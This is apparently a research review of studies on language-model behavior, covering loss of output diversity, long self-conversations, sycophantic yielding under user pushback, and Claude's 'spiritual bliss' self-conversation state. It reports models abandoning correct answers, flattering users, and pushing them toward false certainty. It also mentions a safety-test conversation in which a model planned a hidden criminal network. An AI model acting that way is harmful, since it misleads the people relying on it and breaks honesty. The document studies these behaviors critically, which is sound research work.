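The reward explanation of mode collapse predicts that a model can still give rarer answers but seldom does. In Zhang and colleagues' work on verbalized sampling, raters' preference for typical text sharpens the model's original probabilities toward its most likely answers, so a user who asks a few times will probably never see the rarer ones.

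Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers, with a probability for each. A reward that narrowed the model's choice of a single joke may have had less effect on its choice of a list of jokes. Asking for a list could then recover some of the variety the model had before preference training. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) say the method improves diversity but only partly addresses quality and does not target novelty.

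Chen and colleagues' own method also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It searches for system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message) that make the model behave in different ways, then picks one at random for each reply. Across four creative tasks and three models, an automated judge's diversity rating rose from 1.92 to 3.43 out of 5, while its quality rating fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

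When a prompt restores variety, it shows that the model could give more varied answers than it usually did, but not that rewards caused the narrowing. Answers in a list would probably be more varied than separate replies anyway, because the model can avoid repeating earlier ones. A fair control would ask for a list of the same length without probabilities. The probabilities may also be a poor guide to how typical an answer is. When Lingo and Chhajer had GPT-5-mini estimate how likely another model was to suggest each idea, the estimates had a correlation of only −0.07 with the idea's distance from the average of the whole collection.

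Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training would test the reward account better. If that training narrowed the range of answers to ordinary requests, asking for a distribution should add little variety before the training and more afterwards.

### A plateau over 1,000 rounds

Conversations might reduce variety further. In Kong and colleagues' main experiment, three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds without a task. Their prompt said that they existed in an infinite space and could do anything they wanted. Each copy could read recent messages and older ones that the software retrieved from a stored memory. The researchers did three runs each with GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three older models.

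The researchers divided each run into blocks of 10 rounds and measured the cosine distance between each block's embedding and that of the first. This distance is zero for texts with the same embedding and larger for less similar ones. It rose quickly and then leveled off. Over the last 500 rounds, it averaged 0.19 and grew by only about 0.001 per 100 rounds.

They also tested whether the start of a conversation predicts where it levels off. Using single rounds instead of blocks, they fitted this curve to the first 50:

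distance from round 1 = plateau · (1 − e^(−γ·(t − 1)))

Here t is the round and γ sets how quickly the curve approaches the plateau. The predictions for rounds 951 to 1,000 were off by 0.06 on average and had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual distances. Predicting so far ahead is a demanding test, but the paper doesn't compare these predictions with simply assuming that the distance would stay at its round-50 level. Part of the correlation could also come from lasting differences between the five models.

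Kong and colleagues call the overall pattern "semantic collapse" and suggest that it comes from models repeatedly conditioning on their own output.

### What constant variety would look like

A plateau in distance from the start is also what one would expect from a conversation whose variety never changes. Suppose the embeddings vary around a fixed average, with total variance V. Nearby rounds tend to be alike, so let the correlation between rounds k steps apart be g^k, with g between 0 and 1. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared distance, which gives

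expected distance between rounds k steps apart = V · (1 − g^k)

With V = 0.2 and g = 0.8, the distance from the first round is 0.04 after one step, 0.07 after two and 0.18 after ten, approaching 0.2. This is the curve the researchers fitted, with V as the plateau and γ = −ln g. In this example, measuring the distance from any later round would give the same curve.

An experimenter could therefore measure distances from round 501 as well as from round 1. If the conversation has narrowed, the distances from round 501 should level off at a lower value. Kong and colleagues report a similar change of starting point only for a version of Qwen-7B that they trained to be more varied.

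The disappearance of rare words has the same problem. The researchers picked words that were rare in the first 40 rounds and followed them to round 200. Only 17% were still in use in the last 10 rounds, compared with 92% of the most common words. But a word that a model uses on average once every 40 rounds has only about a 22% chance of appearing in any 10 rounds, and words chosen because they appeared once will often be rarer. If word frequencies follow the endless list, about 11% of the rare words should appear in the last 10 rounds. The observed 17% is between these values, so it is little evidence that the models were losing their rare words.

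The paper has no resampling baseline for this result, although it has one for vocabulary growth. The comparison with that baseline suggests the opposite, since the models introduced new words faster than independent draws would have.

Other measures in the paper do not depend on the starting point. One is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a sample, so ten identical passages count as one and ten unrelated passages as ten. For samples of ten short passages, the score fell from 7.16 in the first third of the conversations to 6.96 in the last third. The 95% interval for the change excludes zero, which is evidence against constant variety, but the fall is only about 3%.

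The fall in the effective number of topics, from 2.4 to 1.6, is larger, and it held across 60 combinations of settings and starting points for the topic model. However, the researchers fitted that model to whole conversations. If a conversation left its opening subjects and spent 900 rounds on others, the model would learn the later subjects best and might describe the opening as a mixture of several topics. The fall would then show that the conversation had changed, but not that it had narrowed. Fitting the topics to equal amounts of early and late text would help distinguish a change of subject from a narrowing.

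Later blocks also compressed better when the compression program could use the preceding conversation. A longer history gives the program more text to match, so this could happen even if variety didn't decline. The researchers compared each run's history with histories from other runs of the same model, and with shuffled and reversed versions of its own. The true history's advantage grew over time in all three comparisons. This is better evidence of change, as long as the early blocks had as much history as the late ones.

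### The comparison with people

Kong and colleagues sampled 2,000 Reddit threads to measure how varied human discussions are. In a second comparison, they gave four models the opening questions of six threads and compared equal amounts of text. The last two rows below come from that comparison and show the Vendi score divided by the number of passages, which has a maximum of 1.

| Measure | People | Models |
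|---|---|---|
| Distance of the second message from the first | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Distance of message 92 from the first | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average Vendi score | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Change in Vendi score from early to late | +0.025 | −0.015 |

The human threads plateaued almost at once, and after that they moved away from their first message less than the models did. A plateau therefore doesn't distinguish the models from humans. They differ mainly in their level of variety, which was already much lower for the models at the second message.

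Part of the gap arose because Reddit comments differed in length from the models' messages, and because a thread had many more participants than the three copies in a model conversation. Adjusting for length reduced the average difference in distance from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25, and adjusting for the number of participants reduced the difference in Vendi scores from 0.31 to 0.23. The models' messages were still much less varied than people's comments on the same questions.

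Over time, the models' Vendi score fell by 0.04 relative to the human score, only about an eighth of the average gap between them. Most of the gap was therefore there from the start, as one would expect if training had made the models' output less varied. The context may have reduced the variety a little further.

### Attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, mixtures of models, larger groups and changes to memory. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant increase in variety only with the specially trained Qwen-7B.

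The choice of measure can reverse the apparent effect of temperature on variety. When the temperature was raised from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold, but its average embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At the higher temperature, the models often produced fragments of words, code and several languages. Two pages of such text may have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

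The other null results are less conclusive than they might seem from the number of interventions, because most conditions had only three runs per model and could have missed large effects. One prompt, which told the copies to treat their earlier messages as a blacklist and choose a new direction, increased the average distance from the start in all four models, by between 0.02 and 0.09. The largest increase was in GPT-4-mini, from a baseline of about 0.12. None of the four increases was significant on its own, but a larger experiment might well find a useful effect.

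Only reinforcement learning, which the researchers applied to Qwen-7B during the conversations, had a significant positive effect. It rewarded replies that differed from recent messages, the opening rounds and the other copies' messages. The distance between separate runs rose by 0.26. The distance from the first block rose by 0.40, but the increase was only 0.09, and no longer significant, when measured from the second block.

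In the transcripts, each run had jumped early into its own kind of nonsense and stayed there. One repeated variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code. Because the runs were stuck on different nonsense, the score for variety between runs went up while each run became more repetitive. An experimenter who rewards or reports a single diversity score should therefore also check variety within runs and whether the text still makes sense.

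### Agreement, safety training and copying

Kong and colleagues tested whether the conversations lacked variety because the copies were sycophantic and kept agreeing with one another. They used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, on Llama 3 8B. The steering reduced the model's preference for answers that matched a user's stated views by 58%. It also had side effects, such as making the model begin its answer with "No" when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. The steered model's conversations were no more varied, which counts against sycophancy as the main cause in Llama 3 8B, although three runs could have missed a modest contribution.

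They also ran a single copy of each model alone. Its distance from the start leveled off similarly, so the plateau doesn't require agreement between speakers. But constant variety also produces a plateau, so this result does little to explain why the model's range was narrow.

To test whether safety training reduces variety, the researchers used two "uncensored" models, which other developers had trained to refuse fewer requests. These models' outputs were no more varied than those of the standard models. But training a model to refuse less does not undo the rest of its post-training, so the test can't rule out preference training as a cause. The comparison is also limited because the models came from different families.

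Base models are more informative here because they have had no preference training. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, had base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B exchange 50 messages, 25 from each. By their count, 35 of 50 conversations became repetitive, so this can evidently happen without preference training. But these models saw only the latest message, and word-for-word repetition is a more extreme outcome than a narrow range of subjects.

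To look for a possible mechanism, Kong and colleagues replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined its induction heads, which help a model copy from its context. They studied 759 cases in which a word had already been followed by several different continuations. On average, the model scored the most common earlier continuation 3.9 points higher than the alternatives, making it about 50 times as likely. The heads also paid more attention to places where that continuation had appeared.

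This shows that the model could copy, but not that copying narrowed the conversations. The most common continuation in a transcript is often also the most common one in English, so the model might have preferred it anyway. Removing the earlier examples and measuring the preference again would show how much of it came from the context.

Two interventions come closer to testing feedback, and neither supports it. In one, the researchers removed GPT-4-mini's stored memory, which should have weakened feedback from old messages, but variety fell. In the other, they penalized words that would make Llama 3 8B's replies resemble messages from the last three rounds. The replies' distance from the start averaged 0.11, compared with 0.14 under ordinary decoding. But the penalized version always chose the highest-scoring word, while the ordinary version sampled at random. A control that always chose the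 top word without the penalty would show whether the loss of randomness hid a benefit from the penalty.

There is better evidence that context affects where each conversation goes. At temperature zero, a model's runs differed mainly in the copies' randomly assigned names and speaking order, but Phi-4's runs still ended an average of 0.45 apart. When the researchers grouped blocks by meaning, the groups corresponded to particular runs much more closely than to early or late stages. This is more like the urn, in which small early differences persist, than a gradual narrowing that all runs share.

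An experimenter could measure how context affects variety by comparing a 1,000-round conversation with 100 fresh conversations of 20 rounds. Using only the last 10 rounds of each fresh conversation would exclude the greetings and leave 1,000 rounds on each side. If feedback narrows the conversation, the long one should be less varied than the fresh ones combined. If the copies mainly avoid repeating themselves, it should be more varied, at least until they run out of material. If training alone determines the variety, the two should be about equally varied.

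## What turn-by-turn yielding reveals about sycophancy

It is easier to tell when a model has gone wrong if the user disputes a fact than if the conversation is open-ended and has no right answer. Suppose a user asks how many moons Mars has, the model correctly answers two, and the user keeps insisting on three. An experimenter can then record the turn at which the model changes its answer to three.

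### What each explanation predicts

The simplest reward-shaping explanation is that training taught the model to defer to whatever the user has just said. If so, the model should often yield at the first challenge, and each repetition of the same objection should be equally likely to succeed. If training instead taught it to yield to persistence, a model that has not yet yielded should become more likely to do so as the objections grow in number or force.

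If feedback amplification is the cause, the hazard should fall at first and rise only after a partial concession, such as "You may have a point about a third moon." Until then, all the model's earlier answers in the context are correct, which should make another correct answer more likely. Under repertoire exhaustion, the model would keep its answer until it ran out of counterarguments.

| Explanation | Chance of giving in at the next challenge | After the first concession |
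|---|---|---|
| Deference to the latest message | High at once, then constant | The model recovers when the user stops objecting |
| Learned response to accumulated pressure | Rises with the number or force of objections | Further concessions depend on further pressure |
| Feedback amplification | Falls while the model holds firm, rises after a partial concession | Further concessions become likelier even without more pressure |
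| Repertoire exhaustion | Low until the arguments run out, then high | The model recovers if it gets a new argument |

Many tests end the conversation at the first full concession. They can detect feedback from partial concessions, but not from full ones.

### Warranted changes of mind

A model should change its answer when the user supplies good evidence or when a second look reveals a mistake. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and pushback makes it abandon 10% of its correct answers and fix 40% of its wrong ones. It loses eight correct answers and gains eight, so it still gets 80 right despite changing 16 answers.

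*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting correction rates next to rates of caving, and checking whether pushback corrects at least as many answers as it spoils before calling it harmful. It found that when models couldn't finish their reasoning, caving and self-correction behaved like two outcomes of one tendency to change the answer. When models could finish, the two no longer looked like one tendency, and self-correction became the larger effect.

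Huang and Zhang found that two models responded differently to pushback on arithmetic problems that involved tracking two counters through a short program. When the user mildly questioned an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 65 percentage points. Under most kinds of civil pushback, it showed its working in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without pushback, and these replies usually ended with the correct answer. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Simply counting changed answers would make both models look sycophantic.

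Training or prompting a model to resist pressure can also make it resist good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it with how often they adopted it when a source described as reliable endorsed it. Interventions that reduced deference to the user also reduced acceptance of the source, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 in frontier models). A test that measures only how often a model gives in to the user would miss this problem, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

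Pulipaka and colleagues have separate rules for letting the user's wishes or status shape the first judgment, giving in to pressure later, and refusing to update on new evidence. This separation is useful for studying how behavior changes over a conversation, because a biased first judgment and giving in later may have different causes.

A model's written reasoning can also help show whether it was persuaded or merely gave in. Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning at the turn where models gave in still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and scenario. This suggests that the models often gave in without being persuaded, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced a reply.

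### How the risk changes over a conversation

The table uses Tang and colleagues' results to give a rough estimate of the hazard, which is the average chance per turn that a model still holding its position gives in. It covers their 100 questions with false assumptions and leaves out conversations in which the model failed to state the correct position at turn 1.

| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–25 |
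|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 32% | 11% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The later declines are weak evidence that the models became firmer, since a mixture of easy and hard questions would produce them too. But a mixture can't explain why Gemini's hazard doubled after turn 5. Gemini was still holding firm in 49 conversations at that point, and it gave in within the next five turns in 42 of them. If the hazard had stayed at 15%, the expected number would have been about 27.

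This rise could be a response to accumulated pressure, but the simulated user also had to make a new argument every turn and could adapt to the model's replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro had given in by turn 5 on 50% of the questions against the adaptive user, but on only 20% against a fixed script (both figures include questions it got wrong at the start). Emotional appeals preceded a weaker position in 44% of turns, compared with 22% for plain contradiction. The user chose its tactics in response to the conversation, so this comparison is not randomized.

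Tang and colleagues found that a model's partial concession did not reliably predict that it would later abandon its position. This is tentative evidence against a strong feedback effect, in which conceding a little makes the model more likely to concede further. It is only tentative because the user may have pressed differently after a partial concession.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, ran a larger survival analysis using challenges with fixed wording. They asked nine models 700 questions in 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. The user then challenged the answer up to eight times. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a claim to be an expert, and a suggestion of a particular wrong answer. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations that were still correct after eight rounds counted as censored. The data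 covered 36,951 turns.

The researchers fitted several survival models and divided the conversations by predicted risk. The median time to a wrong answer was a little over four rounds in the high-risk group and more than six in the medium-risk group. Conversations in the low-risk group typically went about the full length of the test without one. The best models correctly predicted which of two conversations would fail sooner about 87% of the time.

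Their figures also suggest that the risk of failure rose over the conversation. Of 140 conversations set aside for testing, 88 failed, at round 5.7 on average. If the risk had been the same in every round, the same number of failures would have come at about round 3.9 on average, and a mix of easy and hard questions would have made that average earlier still. An experimenter would need to vary the order of the challenges to tell whether accumulated pressure or a few especially effective challenges caused the late failures.

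The strongest predictor of failure was an abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next, which the researchers measured as the distance between the messages' embeddings. In one analysis, this distance had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But the messages came from eight templates, so a large distance may mainly indicate which template the user had just used. For example, a move from "Are you sure?" to a specific wrong answer changes the kind of pressure as well as the meaning.

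A greater total distance covered so far seemed to protect the models, multiplying the time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues interpret this as adaptation. But a conversation that fails at round 1 has a total of zero by definition, and a longer one has more distances to add up, so long survival could cause a high total instead of the reverse. This is a particular concern for their analysis of whole conversations. They found an association in the same direction in a Cox regression, which is less vulnerable to the problem because it compares conversations that have reached the same round. However, they also describe the quarter of conversations with the greatest total distance as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with protection.

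Li and colleagues also used one of their models to flag conversations likely to fail within two rounds. It flagged 76% of the conversations that failed before the failure occurred, typically two rounds ahead, but also flagged 19% of those that didn't fail. So some failures have detectable warning signs, but these results don't show what causes the failures.

### Conceding in the first reply

Some sycophancy appears in a chatbot's first reply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied people discussing choices with a chatbot, and also examined its first replies to 60 standard opening messages, which didn't depend on anything the participants had said. The chatbot gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it in 24 of 30 tasks, and the reverse in two. It flattered the user in 29 tasks and criticized the user in none. These levels were similar to those in whole conversations,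 as one would expect if training had given the chatbot a tendency to agree with the latest message.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tracked how 13 assistants' responses changed over five turns. The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese and covered 38 topics, most of them contested, such as a wealth tax. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who was either neutral or committed to one side. It either kept asking for the assistant's opinion (direct probing) or argued about the topic without ever asking for one (indirect probing).

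In a sample of conversations, another model labeled the assistant's position at every turn as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. Of the 289 conversations with a valid label at every turn, only 31.5% had the same label throughout. Labeling errors can't explain most of these changes. Rewording the labeling instructions left 92% of the labels unchanged, which corresponds to an error rate of about 4%. With independent errors at that rate, about 82% of conversations would have five matching labels if the assistant never changed its position.

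The figures for users who took a side show where the two kinds of probing differ.

| | Sided with the user at turn 1 | Sided with the user at turn 5 | Moved to the user's side in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probing | 22% | 71% | 51% |
| Indirect probing | 41% | 78% | 36% |

Nogueira and colleagues say that assistants moved less under indirect probing because they conceded at once, which left little room to drift. That is only partly right, because in 59% of these conversations the assistant had not sided with the user at turn 1. In about 62% of those, it had done so by turn 5, compared with about 65% under direct probing. Arguing with the assistant therefore made it more likely to side with the user at the start, but had little effect on how often it came to do so later in the remaining conversations. This looks like immediate deference followed by a further response to continued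 argument.

Not all of these changes are failures, since an assistant can reasonably adopt a view on a contested topic after hearing good arguments. The quality of the arguments mattered most when the assistant already had a position. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the user, reversed 71% of these positions, while a weaker simulated user reversed 59%. The gap was only about six points when the assistant started out neutral.

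A model's susceptibility also depends on the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on only 5% of topics under direct probing and 8% under indirect probing, the lowest rates of the 13 assistants, even though it readily abandoned correct answers in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test.

Different kinds of pressure may work through different parts of a model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models that answered factual questions correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the final answer at about layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onward. Disabling a small set of early attention heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

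The same heads carried the user's opinion when the user gave it after the model had answered. But a bare "Are you sure?" worked through a different set of heads, which suppressed the original answer. In both cases, a single user message made the model yield, without any earlier concession.

### The effect of being asked again

A model may change its answer just because someone asks again. If the chance of this is 5% in each round, the chance of at least one change in eight rounds is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. None of the eight challenges in *Time-to-Inconsistency* was neutral, so the study can't show how many failures would have happened without pressure.

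Huang and Zhang's replay includes the necessary control, which asks for the answer again without pushback. In that control, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on the longer arithmetic problems.

Some change is normal because models sample their answers randomly. If a model gives one of two answers with probability p, two independent draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. The models generally changed their answers less often than this because having their earlier answer in the context made them more likely to repeat it.

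Pushback had much larger effects when a model was undecided. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on 240 moral scenarios many times. Averaged over the models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on scenarios where a model's verdicts varied than on those where its verdict was always the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the rate of changed verdicts by 92 points on ten scenarios with varied verdicts, compared with 26 points overall. But in the three models most affected by opinions, about half of the total effect came from the scenarios where the model had always given the same verdict, which were much more numerous.

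Nogueira and colleagues provide a similar check with users who took no side but kept pressing for an opinion. By turn 4, 96% of the assistants' replies to these users took a side. Much of the shift away from neutrality under direct probing may therefore be a response to repeated requests to choose. To measure sycophancy, an experimenter should test whether the side the assistant chooses changes with the user's view.

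### At which training stage yielding appears

Huang and Cai ran their planted-verdict test on 741 checkpoints of 30 models, from early pretraining to the released versions, to see when yielding develops. A score of 0.2 below means that an opposing opinion made the model abandon the verdict 20 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did.

| Model | When yielding appeared | Score |
|---|---|---|
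| K2-Horizon 3.7B | By the first pretraining checkpoint measured | No sustained trend afterwards |
| Olmo 3 7B | In a late phase of pretraining that introduced instruction-like data | Rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps |
| Apertus v1 8B | During training on example responses | Rose from 0.10 to 0.27 |

Most of the models already yielded before post-training, which reduced yielding in one version of Olmo 3 7B and increased it in another. Across 29 models, the median absolute change in yielding from the base model to the released one was 0.11. Rewards based on human preferences therefore can't be the general origin of yielding, although they can raise or lower it, as Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped preference labels had already shown.

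Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions made a model yield. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in each released model from its earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models can therefore yield equally often but on different questions, and an average score would not show the difference.

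The checkpoint from training on example responses often predicted part of the pattern too, so preference training was not the only cause. Huang and Cai's test uses a single challenge, so it doesn't show whether training changes how a model responds to a fifth objection. An experimenter could test this by giving several checkpoints the same conversation history with one, three or five objections.

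### User and chatbot as one feedback loop

In most of these tests, the user stays on one side whatever the model says. Real users may become more confident when a chatbot agrees with them, then express their views more strongly and receive more agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this loop with a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one.

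In each round, the user states one of the two claims, picked at random in proportion to their current belief in each. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports on one. With a fixed probability π, it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the claim the user just stated, even if the report is false. Otherwise it replies impartially, picking one of the two pieces at random and reporting it truthfully. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

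Each piece of evidence favors the true claim 60% of the time, so each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 toward one claim or the other. A user who starts at even odds becomes at least 99% confident in the false claim once the replies supporting it outnumber those supporting the true claim by 12, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a chatbot that doesn't adapt to the user. With the same probability π, it makes a random claim about the evidence, whatever the user believes. A short calculation shows why adapting matters. For a user who is almost certain of the false claim, the chance that the next reply supports it is

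sycophantic chatbot: π + 0.4·(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.6·π

random chatbot: 0.5·π + 0.4·(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.1·π

The sycophantic chatbot tends to strengthen the false belief when π is above one sixth. The random chatbot tends to weaken it unless π is 1, in which case its replies contain no information.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. False certainty was rare with an impartial chatbot but occurred in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. With a random chatbot, the rate at π = 1 should be about 23%, since random replies sometimes produce a lead of 12. The sycophantic chatbot produced more false certainty than the random one at every tested value of π above zero. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence or warning the user about sycophancy reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it.

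The chatbot in this simulation is no more sycophantic in round 100 than in round 1. If a user spirals, the chatbot endorses the false claim more often only because the user states it more often. An experimenter who plotted these endorsements could wrongly attribute the rise to feedback inside the model. Replaying a fixed set of user messages would break the loop between user and chatbot, and the plot would no longer rise.

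The simulation shows that mutual influence can produce false certainty even when the user reasons well within the model's assumptions. It can't show how often this happens to real people, who can consult other sources, ignore the chatbot or leave. Chandra and colleagues consider their ideal reasoner an upper bound on human resistance, but a stubborn person who barely responds to the chatbot could resist better. The researchers chose plausible values for the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversations instead of estimating them from real chats. A study could randomly assign people to a chatbot that responds to their own views or to one whose replies match someone else's views.

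### The missing test

The evidence favors a learned tendency to defer to the user's latest message, with continued pressure adding to it in at least some models. Models often yield in their first reply, a single message can be enough to make them yield, and the type of pressure has a large effect. The evidence is weaker that preference rewards created the tendency, because it usually appears before preference training. The repertoire exhaustion explanation remains largely untested because these studies didn't measure how many counterarguments a model had or give it new ones.

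It is also unclear how much a model's own concessions contribute to later yielding. Huang and Zhang showed that an earlier reply can affect it. When they planted a complete, correct derivation as Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, pushback raised the rate of abandoning that answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the planted answer contained only the result. But it was uncertain whether a derivation gave the same protection on new problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse effect when presented with an opposing opinion. The experiment also varied only how well a single answer was argued, so it did not test the effect of an earlier concession.

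The missing test is to rewrite the model's concessions while keeping the user's words fixed. An experimenter could take conversations in which the model conceded something at turn 3 and replace the concession with a firm statement of the correct answer. A control version would reword the reply but keep the concession. If conceding once makes the model more likely to concede again, it should concede less often in later turns after the firm statement than in the control. About 24 conversations per version would usually be enough to distinguish a later concession rate of 70% from one of 30%.

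The user's messages have to make sense in both versions, as "I still think it's three" would. The experimenter could also insert a concession into conversations where the model had held firm, to see whether one concession is enough to lead to more.

A brief literature search found no study that has run this test on sycophancy. The closest is *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, in which Li and colleagues replayed fixed user messages for tasks such as coding and math. They also edited one earlier reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one edit improved the result in 64% of these conversations, but most edits made no difference. Replacing all the earlier replies with neutral text had almost the same effect whether or not it matched their length. Editing concessions one at a time in the same way would show whether the first has more influence than later ones.

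## Rival explanations of where self-conversations end

In a self-conversation, two copies of a model talk to each other with no user to hold a fixed position, so a habit can pass back and forth between them without interruption. Researchers disagree about why these conversations end so strangely.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic described this state in its May 2025 system card, or pre-release test report, for Claude Opus 4. It connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

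Anthropic gave the 90% to 100% figure only for the early talk of consciousness, and said "most" conversations reached the spiritual themes. Later accounts often apply the figure to the whole progression.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times on average, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total, so the average is almost useless for describing a typical conversation.

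The state also appeared in automated safety tests, where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role. About 13% of these conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, the model began by planning a hidden criminal network and ended with short Buddhist verses. The state can therefore arise without an open-ended prompt.

When Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation, the copies stopped after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they rarely reached the spiritual themes.

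### Later Claude models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The spiritual ending had disappeared in every model from the 4.5 generation onward.

| Model | Most common subject | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss in 32% of conversations |
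| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance | Single emoji in 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience | Circular talk about being unable to finish in 55% |

The average number of emoji per conversation also varied, from 1,306 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.2 in Claude Opus 4.5, with 37 in Claude Mythos Preview. In some conversations, the copies began with a small task they had invented but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has no section on self-conversation.

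### The proposed explanations

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander argues that a small bias grows when two instances of Claude talk to each other, much as repeated copying distorts an image. The bias would come from training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, which Alexander suggests gave it the character of someone with those traits, "kind of a hippie". The resulting interest in consciousness would be too weak to affect an answer about flatworm genetics, but it could grow over many turns when the instances have nothing else to talk about.

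*Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish about their research at Anthropic, discusses this idea. Bowman thought it was about right, because fine-tuning seems to teach models to make conversations warmer and more curious. Fish was surprised that one tendency dominated so consistently when Claude has many others, and suggested that it might be subtly stronger than the rest.

As a rough calculation, suppose two traits start out equally rare, and one grows by 25% per turn while the other grows by 20%. After 30 turns, the faster-growing trait is only 3.4 times as common as the other. A trait with a slight advantage would therefore win often, but probably not nearly always. In Anthropic's published sample conversations, the copies were already asking about each other's experience in their opening messages, so their tendency to raise the subject was not slight, at least in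 conversations between two AIs.

A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, sets out three kinds of explanation. Its author favors conversational dynamics, in which every message moves the conversation further in some direction until it can go no further. The conversation might become simpler, more confident, more focused on itself, or harder to contradict. Statements such as "everything is one" would be an extreme on several of these scales. The post suggests that conversations might become simpler because the speakers have converged and have less left to say, which is the proposal closest to repertoire exhaustion.

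The post also considers whether the models prefer bliss, or reach it because they have no user to help and so can't satisfy their usual preferences. Another possible explanation in the post is model limitations. For example, identical copies might confuse their identities, or fall back on spiritual language because it requires them to keep track of less.

One commenter thought that Anthropic had practically proved the preference account, because Claude Opus 4 praised the transcripts it was shown and described such states as joyous. A reply pointed out that calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation toward it. The praise is weak evidence of steering, because Claude would probably praise many other states that its self-conversations never reach. For example, designing a cheap water filter was one of the highest-rated tasks in Anthropic's tests of which tasks the model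 chose, yet the copies didn't turn to water filters when they were free to talk about anything.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions that follow from simple versions of these accounts. Their proposers did not make them in this form.

| Explanation | Different models | Different openings | Mixed pairs | Option to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained bias enlarged by feedback | Endings differ with training | Distant openings delay the ending | Ending reflects both models, especially the one with the stronger habit | Leaving early prevents the full growth |
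| Conversational dynamics alone | Endings are alike | Endings are alike | Same ending as in self-conversation | No clear prediction |
| Preference for the state | Endings differ with preferences | Copies steer back to the same ending | Each model steers toward its own ending | Copies stay until they reach the state |
| Model limitations | More capable models avoid the state | Demanding subjects bring it on sooner | Less confusion of identity | No clear prediction |
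| Repertoire exhaustion | Timing depends on the repertoire | Narrow subjects end sooner | New material delays the ending | Copies leave when they run out |

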